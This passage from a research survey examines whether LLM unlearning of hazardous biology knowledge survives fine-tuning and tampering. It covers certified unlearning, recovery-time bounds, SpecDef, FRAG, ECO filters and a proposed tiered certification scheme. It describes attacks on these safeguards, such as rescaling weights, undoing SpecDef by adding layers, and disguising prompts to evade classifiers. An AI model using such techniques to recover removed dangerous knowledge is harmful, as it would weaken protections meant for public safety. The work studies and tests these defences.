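Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from about 26% to 63% after unlearning with plain NPO, but only to 36% from about the same starting score after NPO with BECON. Since the original model scores about 64%, the attack recovered nearly all of the lost score in the first case and roughly a quarter in the second. BECON is a large improvement, but the attack used far fewer samples than the 1,020 questions in the re-test.

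Nguyen and colleagues used larger budgets when they tested whether fine-tuning could make a chat model answer harmful requests. At the two lowest of six learning rates, about 1% of the BECON model's replies were harmful. This rose to 34% at the next rate and about 55% at the highest, roughly the same as for TAR. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

These tests are hard to compare because the budgets differ so much, and few of the attacks were designed for the defence they faced:

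| Method | Largest fine-tuning test described above | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with supplied documents |
| MCU | Four fifths of the benchmark's questions | One, by its developers |
| UMU | A tenth of the forgotten facts | Left for future work |
| BECON | 60 forget-set samples for biology | Ordinary fine-tuning with more samples or more passes |

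Adapted attacks matter because a defence can work by making only one kind of training difficult. Rosati and colleagues, for instance, attacked earlier defences by rescaling a model's weights before fine-tuning. Developers have begun to test their own methods with adapted attacks, as Sondej and colleagues did with RepSelect, but they have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works.

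## What can be guaranteed about the time an attacker needs

Tests show how long a model withstood the attacks someone tried, but a guarantee would also have to cover untried attacks. Even then, it couldn't rule out the knowledge coming back. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that someone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so changes to the weights can only increase the effort recovery takes. The most a certificate could guarantee is a minimum amount of effort, such as a number of training steps.

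### Certified unlearning

"Certified unlearning" sounds like such a promise, but it comes from research on privacy and guarantees something else. A developer who deletes someone's data wants to show that the resulting model is practically the same as one retrained without the data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one (after the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget). In the definition that Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, adopt, unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

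Pr(U is in T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R is in T) + δ, and
Pr(R is in T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U is in T) + δ.

For example, if ε is 0.5, δ is 0.01, and retraining has a 10% chance of producing a model in T, unlearning must have a chance between 5.5% and 17.5%. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal.

T could be the set of models in which a particular attack would restore the capability within 100 steps. The certificate therefore applies to fine-tuning, but only by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. If 10% of retrained models would gain the capability that quickly, at most 17.5% of unlearned ones would. The definition does not limit how quickly a retrained model can learn, so if every retrained model would gain the capability in ten steps, the unlearned model could too and still meet the definition.

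An unlearning certificate covers chosen training examples, but a capability can come from many sources. Deleting one virology paper makes little difference if the model was trained on a thousand others. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) proposes guaranteeing a model's outputs instead, for instance with a limit on how often it gives a harmful answer. But the statistical method assumes that the prompts used to calibrate it are like the ones the model will later receive, and an attacker looks for unusual prompts. The guarantee also wouldn't apply if someone changed the weights.

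Even the privacy guarantee is hard to get for a large model. Basaran and colleagues calculate one step towards the retrained model, find an upper limit Δ on the distance that remains, and then add random noise to every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

or about 6.2Δ for the values above. In a model with a billion weights, the noise would have a total length of about 200,000 times Δ. Their formula for Δ also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks.

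A survey, *SoK* (2026), describes extensions to deep networks that combine noise with fine-tuning. Some of these guarantees hold for any starting model, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains why that requirement can be too strong. If such a method guaranteed good accuracy in fewer steps than retraining, a developer could apply it to random weights and get a good model faster than by training one, which is a contradiction.

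### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the guarantee that a developer of an open model would need. (Domenic Rosati also led the learning-rate re-test.) An attack A starts from the released weights θ and trains on a chosen set of data. Its *recovery time* is the first step at which the average loss on that data falls to a threshold κ:

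τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ κ.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from the model at release, such that

B ≤ τ(θ, A) for every attack A in a stated family.

If B is 5,000, no attack in the family can reach the threshold in fewer than 5,000 steps. A certificate with a B of 1 is useless, since every attack needs at least one step. An experiment can only set an upper limit on B. If an attack succeeds in 66 steps, B can't be more than 66 for any family that includes that attack.

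The family of attacks has to specify the numerical format in which the model is tested, as well as the training data and the learning rate. Proud and Fram made a model unlearn the programming language Perl, then attacked it by retraining it with 32-bit weights. After the gentlest attack, 82% of the recovered ability disappeared when they tested the model in the usual 16-bit format, because rounding erased many of the small changes. After stronger attacks, nearly all of the recovered ability remained, so rounding is no defence, but the same attack can have two different recovery times depending on the format.

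### Why missing information is not enough

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about the dangerous material does not necessarily take long to learn it. B therefore cannot be calculated just from how much the model knows about that material. Deeb and Roger defined removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the forgotten fact, but removal in this sense does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time.

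Suppose the input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model's output is a·x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step of size 1 changes a from 0 to 1 and makes every answer right. Any formula for B that uses only the amount of information must give the same value for all models with zero information, including this one, so that value can't be more than 1.

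Real models are nothing like this one, and a certificate could exclude it by covering only a narrower class of models. The guarantee would then depend on the properties that define that class as well as on the missing information.

Their second argument is that the same model can be written in different ways. Suppose the output is a·b·x. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten changes how fast the model learns but not what it outputs. For example, a model with a = 1 and b = 0 and a model with a = 10 and b = 0 both output 0 for every input before the attack. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss threshold of 0.01, the first needs about 130 steps to learn that the answer is x, and the second needs one. In general, under plain gradient descent, dividing a weight by ten makes it learn a hundred times faster relative to its original size, and multiplying it by ten has the opposite effect.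 If B is the same for all versions of a model, it can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest.

They confirmed this on a small language model, Pythia-160M, with an added part that initially output zero for every text. They released versions that differed only in the scale of some frozen weights. At full scale, the model typically learned to classify news articles in one step. At a fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at the smallest scales it hadn't learned after 500. A higher learning rate would have cancelled the difference completely, except where the scale was exactly zero.

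#### A model with one weight

Conversely, a model can keep all the information about an example and still learn it slowly. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model whose output is its single weight, θ. One harmful example has the label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The others are safe and have the label 0. The loss is ½(θ − label)².

Suppose θ starts at 0 and training takes five steps at a rate of 0.5, with one harmful example and four safe ones. Each step moves θ halfway to the current label. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5Y. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.5Y and the four safe examples then halve it four times, to 0.03125Y. An attacker now trains on the harmful example at a rate of 0.1. Each step reduces the distance to Y by a tenth, which multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.01 is therefore

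ln(starting loss ÷ 0.01) ÷ (−2 ln 0.9), rounded up.

| Harmful example | Weight at release | Starting loss | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen last | 0.5Y | 0.125 | 12 |
| Seen first | 0.03125Y | 0.469 | 19 |
| Never seen | 0 | 0.5 | 19 |

In the first two cases, the sign of the weight reveals Y exactly, so both models contain the same information about the harmful example. Yet one recovers in 12 steps and the other in 19, the same number as a model that was never trained on the example. An attacker who knew how the model worked could also skip the training, read the sign and set the weight to Y.

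On Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the model had seen the target material later in training. The researchers didn't measure how much information those models contained, so only the one-weight model shows that recovery time can differ when the information is exactly the same.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then asked whether the form of the weights could explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning. Language models calculate how much each earlier token matters by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights that produce the queries by a constant and dividing those that produce the keys by the same constant leaves every product, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. This rescaling requires no data or training.

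They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, each with and without rescaling, on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions. They made one pass through the questions, which took 293 updates, and kept another 100 for testing.

| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
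| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the advantage of filtering. Slowing the unfiltered model reversed that advantage, so the model trained on the dangerous material looked more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

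Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning how the weights are written. Their experiment is too small to establish that. They ran each version three times, changing only the order of the questions. They recorded accuracy every 25 updates, so the difference between 125 and 150 updates is a single measurement interval. On the test questions, the rescaled filtered model closed only about three fifths of the gap and remained six points behind the unfiltered one, although with 100 questions this difference could be due to chance.

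More seriously, they didn't rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster. An attacker would use the fastest version of either model, so a fair comparison needs the fastest version of each. The slowed model's result is also hard to interpret. It ended at 42.7% on the test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8% on the whole benchmark for the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning. Different scoring may explain the gap, but rescaling also makes some weights learn much faster, which may have made training unstable.

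No one seems to have repeated the original attack of 10,000 steps on research papers using rescaled weights. Rosati and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their conclusion applies only to these runs and this budget.

The *Deep Ignorance* team doesn't seem to have replied directly. Its lead author, O'Brien (2026), didn't mention the rescaling test in a forum post that autumn, but he wrote that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" because attackers can fine-tune a model or give it the missing documents. He worried that his paper had been too optimistic. In 2025 he had thought that a model's help would add little for people who had such documents, but by the time of the post he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents in work he already knew how to do.

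Rescaling also speeds up relearning after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news into four categories and then made it forget two of them. The model relearned them in 280 steps without rescaling and in 25 steps with it. Its outputs and internal representations were the same with and without rescaling, so hidden information can't explain the difference. This result comes from a single run.

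To guarantee a minimum recovery time, a developer would need an upper limit on how much any allowed step can reduce the loss, from any point the attack might reach. If no step can reduce it by more than b, recovery takes at least (starting loss − κ) ÷ b steps. Measurements at release don't provide such a limit for a large model, because the model's response to training changes as it trains.

### SpecDef

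Rosati and colleagues introduced SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, in the same paper as the learning-rate re-test. The method is meant to control the attack itself by distorting the weights so that training becomes extremely slow or breaks the model.

The method uses curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Gradient descent overshoots in any direction where the learning rate is more than 2 divided by the curvature. Suppose the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in the direction the attacker needs to move. The learning rate must then stay below 0.000002. At a rate of 0.000001, each step covers a millionth of the remaining distance, so it takes about 2.3 million steps to cover 90% of the starting distance.

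To create such steep directions, SpecDef multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that divide by the same factor. The outputs stay the same, and in tests the model's MMLU score changed by less than a point.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology with ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate they tried. With a strong enough distortion from SpecDef, every fine-tuning run damaged the model's general ability to predict text, usually within 20 steps, and its WMDP-Bio score stayed near chance. They count this as a success because a broken model is useless to the attacker. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and a weak distortion can even speed up an attack.

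#### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Multiplying by 1,000,000 once is the same as multiplying by 100 three times, or by 10 six times. If M is the largest such factor in a model with n layers, an attacker can spread each layer's distortion over k layers. This reduces the largest factor to

M^(1/k), by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers.

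Model size grows in proportion to k, but k grows only with the logarithm of the distortion M. A developer who raises M from a thousand to a million therefore doubles the k that the attacker needs.

In a test on a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef distorted every layer. Undoing a distortion of 100,000 by adding layers required about four times as many weights, and undoing one of 10 million required about ten times as many. With the larger distortion, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would deter someone with one small computer, but not a well-funded group. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also merge the added layers with the ones they compensate for.

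Under standard assumptions about the inputs and the functions between layers, the researchers prove that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that slows training by raising the curvature is therefore open to the same attack as SpecDef. The researchers conclude that such defences can help with "safety", by preventing people from removing safeguards accidentally, but can't provide "security" against a determined attacker.

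The proof doesn't cover all the work an attack requires. Recovery time is measured on the assumption that the attacker already has suitable training data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to get than computing power. Filtering may force an attacker to collect dangerous texts, even if the model then learns from them quickly. A certificate that counts only training steps would leave out this benefit.

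### Predicting resistance from the weights

Even without a guarantee, developers could use a quick measure to predict which models will resist fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* proposes the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which depends on which weights unlearning changed as well as by how much. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activation that feeds into it. If that activation is strong on forget-set text but close to zero on retain-set text, training on the retain set will hardly move the weight, so the change from unlearning should last.

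For a weight of size |w|, let f and r be the typical strength of its input on forget-set and retain-set text. The measure calculates

F = |w|·f/r, R = |w|·r/f, and D = (change made by unlearning)².

With F, R and D now standing for the lists of these values over all the weights, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first weight's input is four times as strong on forget-set text as on other text, and the second's is a quarter as strong. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). If unlearning changes only the first weight, the score is 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94. If it changes both equally, the score is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Random damage therefore scores close to zero, however far it moves the weights.

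The researchers tested FRAG on 30 models that had been made to forget invented authors, using fine-tuning on both the forget set and the retain set. Higher FRAG scores went with less recovery, with a rank correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. For the plain distance between the original and unlearned weights, the correlation was only −0.36. Some of the models were made with a pruning method that the researchers had designed on the same principle as FRAG. Without these models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance, so FRAG's advantage doesn't depend on that method.

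But FRAG mostly separates methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change many weights slightly. Out of a maximum of 100, the pruning method scored between 3.0 and 3.7 on average, while gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU all scored below 0.01. Among these four, RMU had the highest average score on both base models but also recovered the most, so a developer who used FRAG to choose between them would have picked the worst.

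There is little evidence on unlearning dangerous knowledge. The main comparison on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions covers three methods on one 14-billion-weight model, and the attack fine-tunes the model only on retain-set data. The pruning method resisted that attack, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

How much unlearning disturbs the rest of the model may also predict whether it withstands fine-tuning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning that took place before the model's loss on retain-set text had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but fine-tuning could usually reverse any later unlearning. The researchers found the 0.1% limit by trial and error on these runs, so it may not hold for other models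 or attacks.

FRAG takes 25 seconds to calculate for a model with a billion weights, while the shortest fine-tuning attack in the same study takes about half an hour, so FRAG is useful for discarding weak candidates before testing the rest. It can't replace those tests, because a developer could raise the score without making the model more resistant, and an attacker can rescale the weights after release.

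## What a tiered certificate would have to test

No one can yet calculate the minimum time an attacker would need to recover unlearned knowledge from a large model, so a certificate could only report that specific attacks had failed within a given budget. Such a report is useful if the attacks resemble what users of the deployed model can do. A chatbot and a downloadable model therefore need different tests, even if their weights are identical.

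### How existing schemes describe an attacker

Security certifiers have long had to decide how strong an attacker a product should withstand. Many use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and its rulebook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (Common Criteria, 2022). Evaluators rate an attack by what the attacker needs to carry it out. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the rulebook to systems that isolate software components from one another, lists five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment.

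Harder attacks get more points. Under the general method described in slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, an attack gets 1 point for time if it takes less than a week and 19 if it takes more than six months. It gets no points for expertise if a layperson could carry it out, and up to 8 if it requires a team with several kinds of expert.

The version for smartcards scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This matters for prompts that take an expert to find but that anyone can then paste into a chatbot. On the smartcard scale, repeating such an attack would get the lowest possible scores, with 3 points for time and none for expertise or inside knowledge. A certifier who considered only how hard the prompt was to find would overestimate the protection.

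Different technologies need different factors for rating how difficult an attack is. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes the attacker's access to sample devices. A version for unlearning would need a factor for access to training data, which can be hard to get.

The closest existing rules for AI are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter the Future of Life Institute republishes as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. When the code came out in July 2025, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported that the underlying rules would become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing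 ones.

Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. They must take into account how they release and distribute the model. Their testers must be at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it the way people are expected to use it. The more a company's case for safety depends on one safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. Unlearning that is the only protection on a downloadable model would need much more testing than unlearning backed up by filters and monitoring.

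The code doesn't specify which attacks to run, for how long, or what result would count as a pass. Its "tiers" classify models by their capabilities, not by what users can do to them.

### An illustrative scheme

The illustrative scheme below has one tier for each level of access. A real certifier would have to justify every number in it.

| | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Released or stolen weights |
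|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Hand-written prompts, conversations over several turns, and automated searches adapted to the unlearning method | All prompt tests, on the standard model and on custom models that testers train through the service | All tests from the other tiers, plus unrestricted fine-tuning, orthogonalization, pruning, rounding, rescaling and combinations of these |
| Budget | 20 working days for a skilled team | Another 20 working days and 40 custom models | 40 combinations of settings for each attack, with fine-tuning runs of up to 10,000 steps |
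| Pass mark | At most 30% on WMDP-Bio after the most successful attack | The same | The same |
| Usefulness check | MMLU and the quality of written replies each fall by no more than a tenth | The same, and custom models still learn the customer's task | The same, and the model still learns new tasks |
| Claim | "No prompt we tried on this system raised accuracy above 30%." | "No custom model we trained exceeded 30% after the provider's own safety steps." | "None of the listed attacks raised accuracy above 30% within the stated budget." |

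In the prompt tier, the testers have the model's weights even though users don't, because the automated search requires them. They also test with and without chat markers, since some prompts work in only one format.

The usefulness check should also include harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, because the overall MMLU score can hide heavy losses there, as it did for RMU.

All three claims cover only what the testers tried, so the knowledge may still be in the model and a better-funded team might recover it.

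### When the provider can unlearn again

The service tier depends on an argument by one of RMU's designers. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had concluded that the method was mostly shallow, and the designer replied that the team had mainly been thinking of customers who fine-tune a model through a provider's interface. In that setting, the provider can apply unlearning after the customer finishes. The designer also welcomed tests against a broader set of attackers.

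This is a good reason not to treat every fine-tuning result as a failure of closed models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning mainly suit commercial services, because they require the provider to control the process. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to run unlearning again.

But only testing can show whether a second round of unlearning would work. In the attacks on RMU described above, researchers measured the model right after fine-tuning, so their results neither support nor refute the designer's argument. A certifier would have to test the provider's whole procedure. The testers would submit training examples, let the provider screen them, fine-tune the model and unlearn again, and then attack the custom model with prompts.

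Customers might find training data that makes the second round of unlearning less effective. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can write data that gets past a provider's screening and still produces harmful behaviour. The second round might also remove some of the biological knowledge that a vaccine company had paid to add. The certificate would be valid only if the provider repeated the unlearning for every custom model, so an auditor would need to check that it did.

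### Why each tier repeats the earlier tests

A certifier could save a lot of work by running only the strongest attack. The reasoning would go like this, where A(a, m) is the accuracy that attack a reaches on model m:

A(any prompt, m) ≤ A(fine-tuning, m) ≤ 30%.

Only the second inequality is a test result. The first assumes that fine-tuning is at least as strong as every prompt attack on every model, including the one under test. If the attacks had a fixed ranking by strength, a test with the strongest could always replace tests with the others. But the experiments show only that some attacks tend to be stronger than others.

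In Che and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning was a weaker attack than the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack on five of 65 models, or about 8%. This isn't a certificate's error rate, because it doesn't measure how often the prompt attack would have crossed the pass mark when fine-tuning had not. That rate matters most for models that withstand fine-tuning, and the comparison included few if any of those, since even the best-scoring version of each of the eight methods exceeded 30% after tampering.

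The shortcut would clearly be misleading for some models, such as the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood long fine-tuning but could still use documents supplied in the prompt.

The tests therefore have to be cumulative. If T is the set of attacks in a tier, the model passes when

the maximum of A(a, m) over all a in T ≤ 30%,

and each tier's set contains the whole set from the tier before. Failure does carry over from one tier to the next, so testers can start with prompts and stop at the first failure.

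The levels of the Common Criteria are cumulative in a similar way. The Swedish certification body, in CSEC's *Scheme note 11* (2013), observed that the two highest levels of vulnerability testing had identical descriptions except for how capable an attacker they assumed. If c is the number of points that the assumed attacker can afford, the level covers

S(c) = all attacks that cost c points or fewer.

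Raising c adds attacks that need more resources and keeps those that need fewer. A product certified at the higher level should therefore also resist the attackers assumed at the lower level, even if resisting an attack that needs more resources doesn't imply resisting one that needs fewer.

GlobalPlatform also acknowledges in its slides that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". A certificate for unlearning would have to test them, because fine-tuning followed by prompts that supplied the missing documents defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

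### A worked example

Che and colleagues' results can be used to test the 30% pass mark. Four of their eight methods kept accuracy at or below 30% under the most effective of the five ordinary prompt attacks. The last two columns give the loss as a share of the original model's score.

| Method | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Loss on MMLU | Loss in quality of written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
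| Representation rerouting | 28% | 66% | 5% | 3% |
| Representation noising | 30% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 67% | 19% | 83% |
| TAR | 29% | 36% | 16% | 85% |

Representation rerouting passes on prompts, at 28%, and is still about as useful as the original model. It clearly fails on weights, at 66%. TAR comes closest to passing on weights, but 36% is still too high. It also fails the usefulness check at every tier, because the model can hardly write fluent text. (The prompt attacks were less thorough than the scheme requires, so even rerouting would need more tests before it got a certificate.)

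A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, about 95% of results should fall within

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, this is about 2.4 points either way for a model that guesses and 2.5 points for one that scores 28%. Representation rerouting's range is therefore about 25.5% to 30.5%, which extends slightly above 30%. A stricter certifier might require the whole range to be below 30%, which means a score of at most 27.5%, or 350 correct answers. Representation noising would then fail, and representation rerouting would be borderline because its published score is rounded.

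Sampling error is small compared with the differences between testers. The two prompt results for the published RMU model, 53.9% and 36.4%, differ by about seven times the margin of error, and testing with more questions wouldn't narrow the gap.

The pass mark would also fail O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which scored 39.9% before any attack even though it had never seen the dangerous papers. A model that scrambles its activations whenever a question mentions viruses could pass. A fairer mark would be a few points above the score of a model that never had the knowledge, where such a model exists. Testers could also hide the answer options from the model, so that skill at multiple choice counts for less.

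### Fine-tuning as a safety margin

Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what untried prompts might achieve. A certifier who followed this advice would require a model to withstand fine-tuning even if users could only prompt it. The EU's code also tells companies to include a safety margin and to allow for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, but it lets them choose the margin's form.

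RMU's history supports this. The first prompt search failed, but a later one recovered most of the lost accuracy. A certifier would therefore have been right to treat RMU's weakness to fine-tuning as a warning that future prompts might succeed.

On the other hand, a strict fine-tuning requirement would reject models that are safe in the way people use them, since users of a closed chatbot, for example, can't fine-tune it. The requirement also wouldn't distinguish better methods from worse ones. Representation rerouting withstood prompts much better than ELM, but both failed by a wide margin after tampering.

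The comparison with engineering is also weaker than it looks. An engineer who designs a bridge for three times the expected load is allowing for more of the same kind of stress, whereas fine-tuning changes the model and so is a different kind of stress from prompting. Nobody knows how to convert an accuracy of 66% after fine-tuning into the accuracy a future prompt might reach.

For prompt-only models, then, fine-tuning makes more sense as a required test without a pass mark. A high score after fine-tuning would mean that the model still holds knowledge that a better prompt could extract. The certifier could respond by requiring a longer prompt search, issuing the certificate for a shorter period and publishing the fine-tuning result beside the prompt result. The test would also show how much protection would be lost if someone stole the weights.

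### Access blocked or knowledge removed

A model can pass a prompt test without any unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ECO that never changes the model's weights. A small classifier estimates whether each prompt concerns a forbidden subject. If so, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts the tokens, and the model gives a poor answer. Other prompts go through unchanged.

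On the usual benchmarks, ECO did better than RMU:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| RMU | 29.7% | 57.5% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 58.9% |

Liu and colleagues chose the noise strength on Zephyr-7B using 100 artificial questions, then reused it for other models. On DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion weights, ECO lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 76.5% to 23.2%, again with no loss on MMLU.

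These models still contain all of the knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could skip the classifier. Łucki and colleagues left ECO out of their tests for this reason. They agreed that it beat the other methods on the benchmarks but didn't count it as unlearning.

ECO's scores are for ordinary questions, and Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't address determined attackers. On a set of dangerous prompts that differed from its training data, the classifier missed about 27%. Suppose the model answers the missed questions as well as the original Zephyr-7B did, and the rest as badly as before. Its accuracy would then be

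0.27 × 64.2% + 0.73 × 24.7% ≈ 35%,

which is above the pass mark. To stay below 30%, the classifier could miss no more than about 13% of disguised questions. ECO could therefore pass or fail the prompt tier depending on how well the testers disguised their questions. Liu and colleagues suggest training the classifier against such attacks, and a better classifier might well pass.

Even much simpler filters can do well on unlearning benchmarks. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) took a model that had learned facts about invented authors and used a keyword search to block any answer containing a forbidden author's name. The filter blocked 92% to 100% of the answers it was meant to block, and no others. They argue that controlling outputs can be enough when users reach a model only through a provider's interface, but they assume that users ask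 ordinary questions and don't try to get around the filter.

If users can only prompt a model, a good filter may be better than unlearning, since it doesn't damage the model's knowledge of harmless biology. But the certificate has to specify what kind of protection it covers. "Access blocked" would mean that the system as a whole kept the knowledge from users during the tests. The certificate would identify the filter and would lapse if the provider switched it off.

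"Knowledge removed" is a much stronger claim, and prompt tests alone can't support it. Testers would have to remove every filter and run the weights tier, even if the company never planned to release the model. An attack may fail only because it was too weak, so testers should also look for other evidence, such as records showing that the developer kept the dangerous texts out of training, or a comparison with a model trained without them. No method in the worked example would qualify for this wording.

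### Fixing the budget

A certificate means little if every developer chooses how hard to attack its own model. According to Hossain and colleagues, research papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams find that the best defences withstand only several hundred. The EU's code generally requires companies to use outside evaluators as well as their own.

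One way to set a budget is to fix the evaluators' effort in advance. A European standard, listed in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), does this by defining the skill each task requires and estimating the work it takes. The 20 working days in the illustrative scheme come from the EU's code, which gives at least 20 as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Time limits are easy to check, but an experienced team will find more in 20 days than an inexperienced one.

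TamperBench fixes the number of attempts instead. Hossain and colleagues applied nine tampering attacks to 21 open models. For each pairing of model and attack, they had a program try 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single learning rate. Every model, including five with special protection, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

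The benchmark measures refusal, so these scores don't show whether any knowledge was missing from the weights. Hossain and colleagues discard any run that lowers the model's general score by more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may agree to harmful requests without being able to help. This rule would need to change in a test of knowledge, where it could hide a real recovery. A model that does badly on history questions but answers questions about viruses correctly is still dangerous. The certifier should record the highest WMDP-Bio score with and without this rule.

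*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) fine-tunes each model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. The intermediate tests are valuable because recovery doesn't always increase with training, as Hu and colleagues found with the Harry Potter books. A certificate should therefore use the highest score at any point in the attack.

TamperTest's overall score is less suitable for a certificate. At each test, Dahlgren and Muhamed calculate

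score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × average accuracy on general tests,

and then combine the scores over the whole attack. A model that gets 70% on WMDP-Bio and 65% on the general tests scores 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.20. A model that guesses on everything scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. One is capable and dangerous, the other is useless, and the score hardly distinguishes them. In the published ranking, an ordinary Llama model with no special protection scored 0.316, ahead of a related model with representation rerouting, at 0.297. Separate limits for danger and usefulness avoid this problem.

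TAR came last. Its average safety value during the attack was 0.917, which corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. This is far worse than guessing, so the model probably failed to give a valid answer to many of the questions. A certifier who saw only the safety value might have concluded that the protection was excellent.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also use only 100 questions per benchmark to save time. If a model's true accuracy is 30%, the margin of error is 9 points either way, too wide to distinguish a passing model from one like TAR, which scores 36%. A certifier could use 100 questions to find the most promising attacks and then run those on the whole benchmark.

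No fixed list of attacks will be enough, however long the testers spend on it, so part of the budget should go to a team that knows exactly how the unlearning method works and designs attacks against it. The team should run the standard attacks too, because adapting the prompt search worked against RMU, but adapting fine-tuning didn't help against RepSelect.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate describes one system, tested with the attacks known at the time. The EU's code handles change by asking companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. They must update the case when one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new tools or abilities, a serious incident happens, or better ways of testing appear. For their most capable models, they generally have to provide an update every six months. A company that deliberately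 changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

A certificate for unlearning could use similar rules:

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a more effective attack | That attack, in every tier where users could carry it out |
| The provider changes or removes a filter | The prompt tier |
| The provider compresses the model | Every test in the current tier, on the compressed version |
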